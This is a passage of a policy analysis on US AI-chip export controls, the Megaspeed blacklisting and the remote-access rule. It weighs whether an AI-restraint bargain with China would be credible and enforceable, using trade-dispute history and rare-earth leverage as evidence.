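The third decision was a delay. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and once a large Nvidia customer, helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Four departments wanted it on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a firm without a licence, but "commerce has the pen", Bessent told CNBC, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

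Accounts conflict on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry. Rhodium Group cites reports that the pause came after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the Justice Department's request, a more ordinary reason, since prosecutors often ask regulators to wait.

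The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. They were the first additions since October 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). The Busan truce was reached that October, so the administration may have been avoiding new listings to protect the truce. Whatever the reason, the US took about two years to penalize one company for a suspected violation.

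Of the four decisions, only the November rule on rented chips clearly raised q. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule was meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before. Treasury's control of the rule may have made American policy firmer for now, but it also means that a change of influence within the administration could reverse it.

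The rule probably also lowered p, because it came with no offer to relax it in exchange for restraint on AI. Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus.

Allies also had reason for doubt. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that would have given close allies easy access to chips. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that system since May 2025. South Korea was in the favoured tier, but according to Bauerle Danzman it now faces conditions for getting chips, including investing in American data centres.

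### Whether China could believe the offer

Chinese commentators treat American talk of AI safety as part of the effort to stay ahead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade saw the safety argument as cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. The commentary *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that their own companies would lose markets if China was excluded.

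These outlets are state-run and have an interest in making the controls look illegitimate, but their reading is close to what many Americans say openly. Bessent defends the controls as a way to keep a lead. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour tight controls argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China slows down too. On that view the controls make American restraint safe, so the United States would need them most while an agreement was in force. Nvidia and its supporters would sell to China with or without an agreement. Neither camp proposes letting China earn chips by limiting its AI, and a Chinese negotiator who listened to both would put p well below one half.

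The United States could raise that estimate by acting first on a small scale. It might license a fixed amount of rented compute for each quarter in which inspectors confirm that China has stayed within a cap, and publish the schedule in the agreement. China would risk little by testing the offer, and the United States could stop after any quarter. The administration could adapt the November rule fairly easily, because it issued the rule without new legislation and can amend it the same way. Congress could still block the exchange by writing the controls into law.

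Allies would find it difficult to guarantee the offer. The Dutch government could promise to resume licences for ASML's machines, but the United States could still stop the deliveries because American law covers many of the machines' parts. This legal reach helps the United States hold a coalition together, but it also prevents allies from assuring China independently.

### If the United States broke the agreement

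Other states have long used disputes at the World Trade Organization to try to make the United States comply with trade rules. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU prepared retaliation worth $2.2 billion, aimed partly at politically important American states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In December 2015 the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year over American meat-labelling rules, and Congress repealed the rules less than two weeks later.

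Smaller countries did worse. Antigua won a case over online gambling and received permission in 2007 to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, but the United States never opened its market as the ruling required. Brazil did better in its dispute over cotton subsidies. After it threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights, the United States paid it $147 million a year from 2010 while keeping most of the subsidies, then settled in 2014 for another $300 million.

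Trade penalties have achieved less when the United States has claimed that its security was at stake. It rejected the 2022 ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs and kept them in place. An American government that secretly trained a forbidden model would almost certainly cite security too, and would see far more at stake than in the tariff dispute.

Allies that rely on American protection would hesitate to use their chokepoints in the chip supply chain against the United States, which could retaliate. ASML makes part of its extreme-ultraviolet light source in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, though far fewer than in Taiwan. Washington has also threatened allies for much less. Bauerle Danzman notes that in March 2026 Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain after it refused to let American forces use shared bases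 for strikes on Iran.

The EU market is a more realistic source of pressure, because the United States sells the EU over €100 billion more in services each year than it buys. Since December 2023, an anti-coercion law has let the EU restrict services, public contracts and intellectual property if a qualified majority of members agrees, so no single member can block a response. But the law only applies when a foreign government uses economic pressure to force a policy change, so responding to a breach of an AI treaty would need separate legislation.

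European governments resisted the United States in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight countries over Greenland. The EU had retaliation ready against €93 billion of American goods, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Falling markets and talks with NATO may have mattered as much as the planned retaliation. Europeans would also find it harder to restrict American AI services that their companies rely on than to put tariffs on American goods such as whiskey.

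That leaves Chinese minerals, which made the United States retreat within months in 2025. China controls about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth supply and nearly all refining, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. It can cut off supplies without help from allies, and doing so could shut down American factories that have nothing to do with AI. Even that might not make Washington give up a model that American leaders considered decisive. Pax Silica's members are also trying to develop other sources of these minerals. If they succeed, China will be less able to punish the United States for breaking an AI agreement, and the United States will be better able to punish China.
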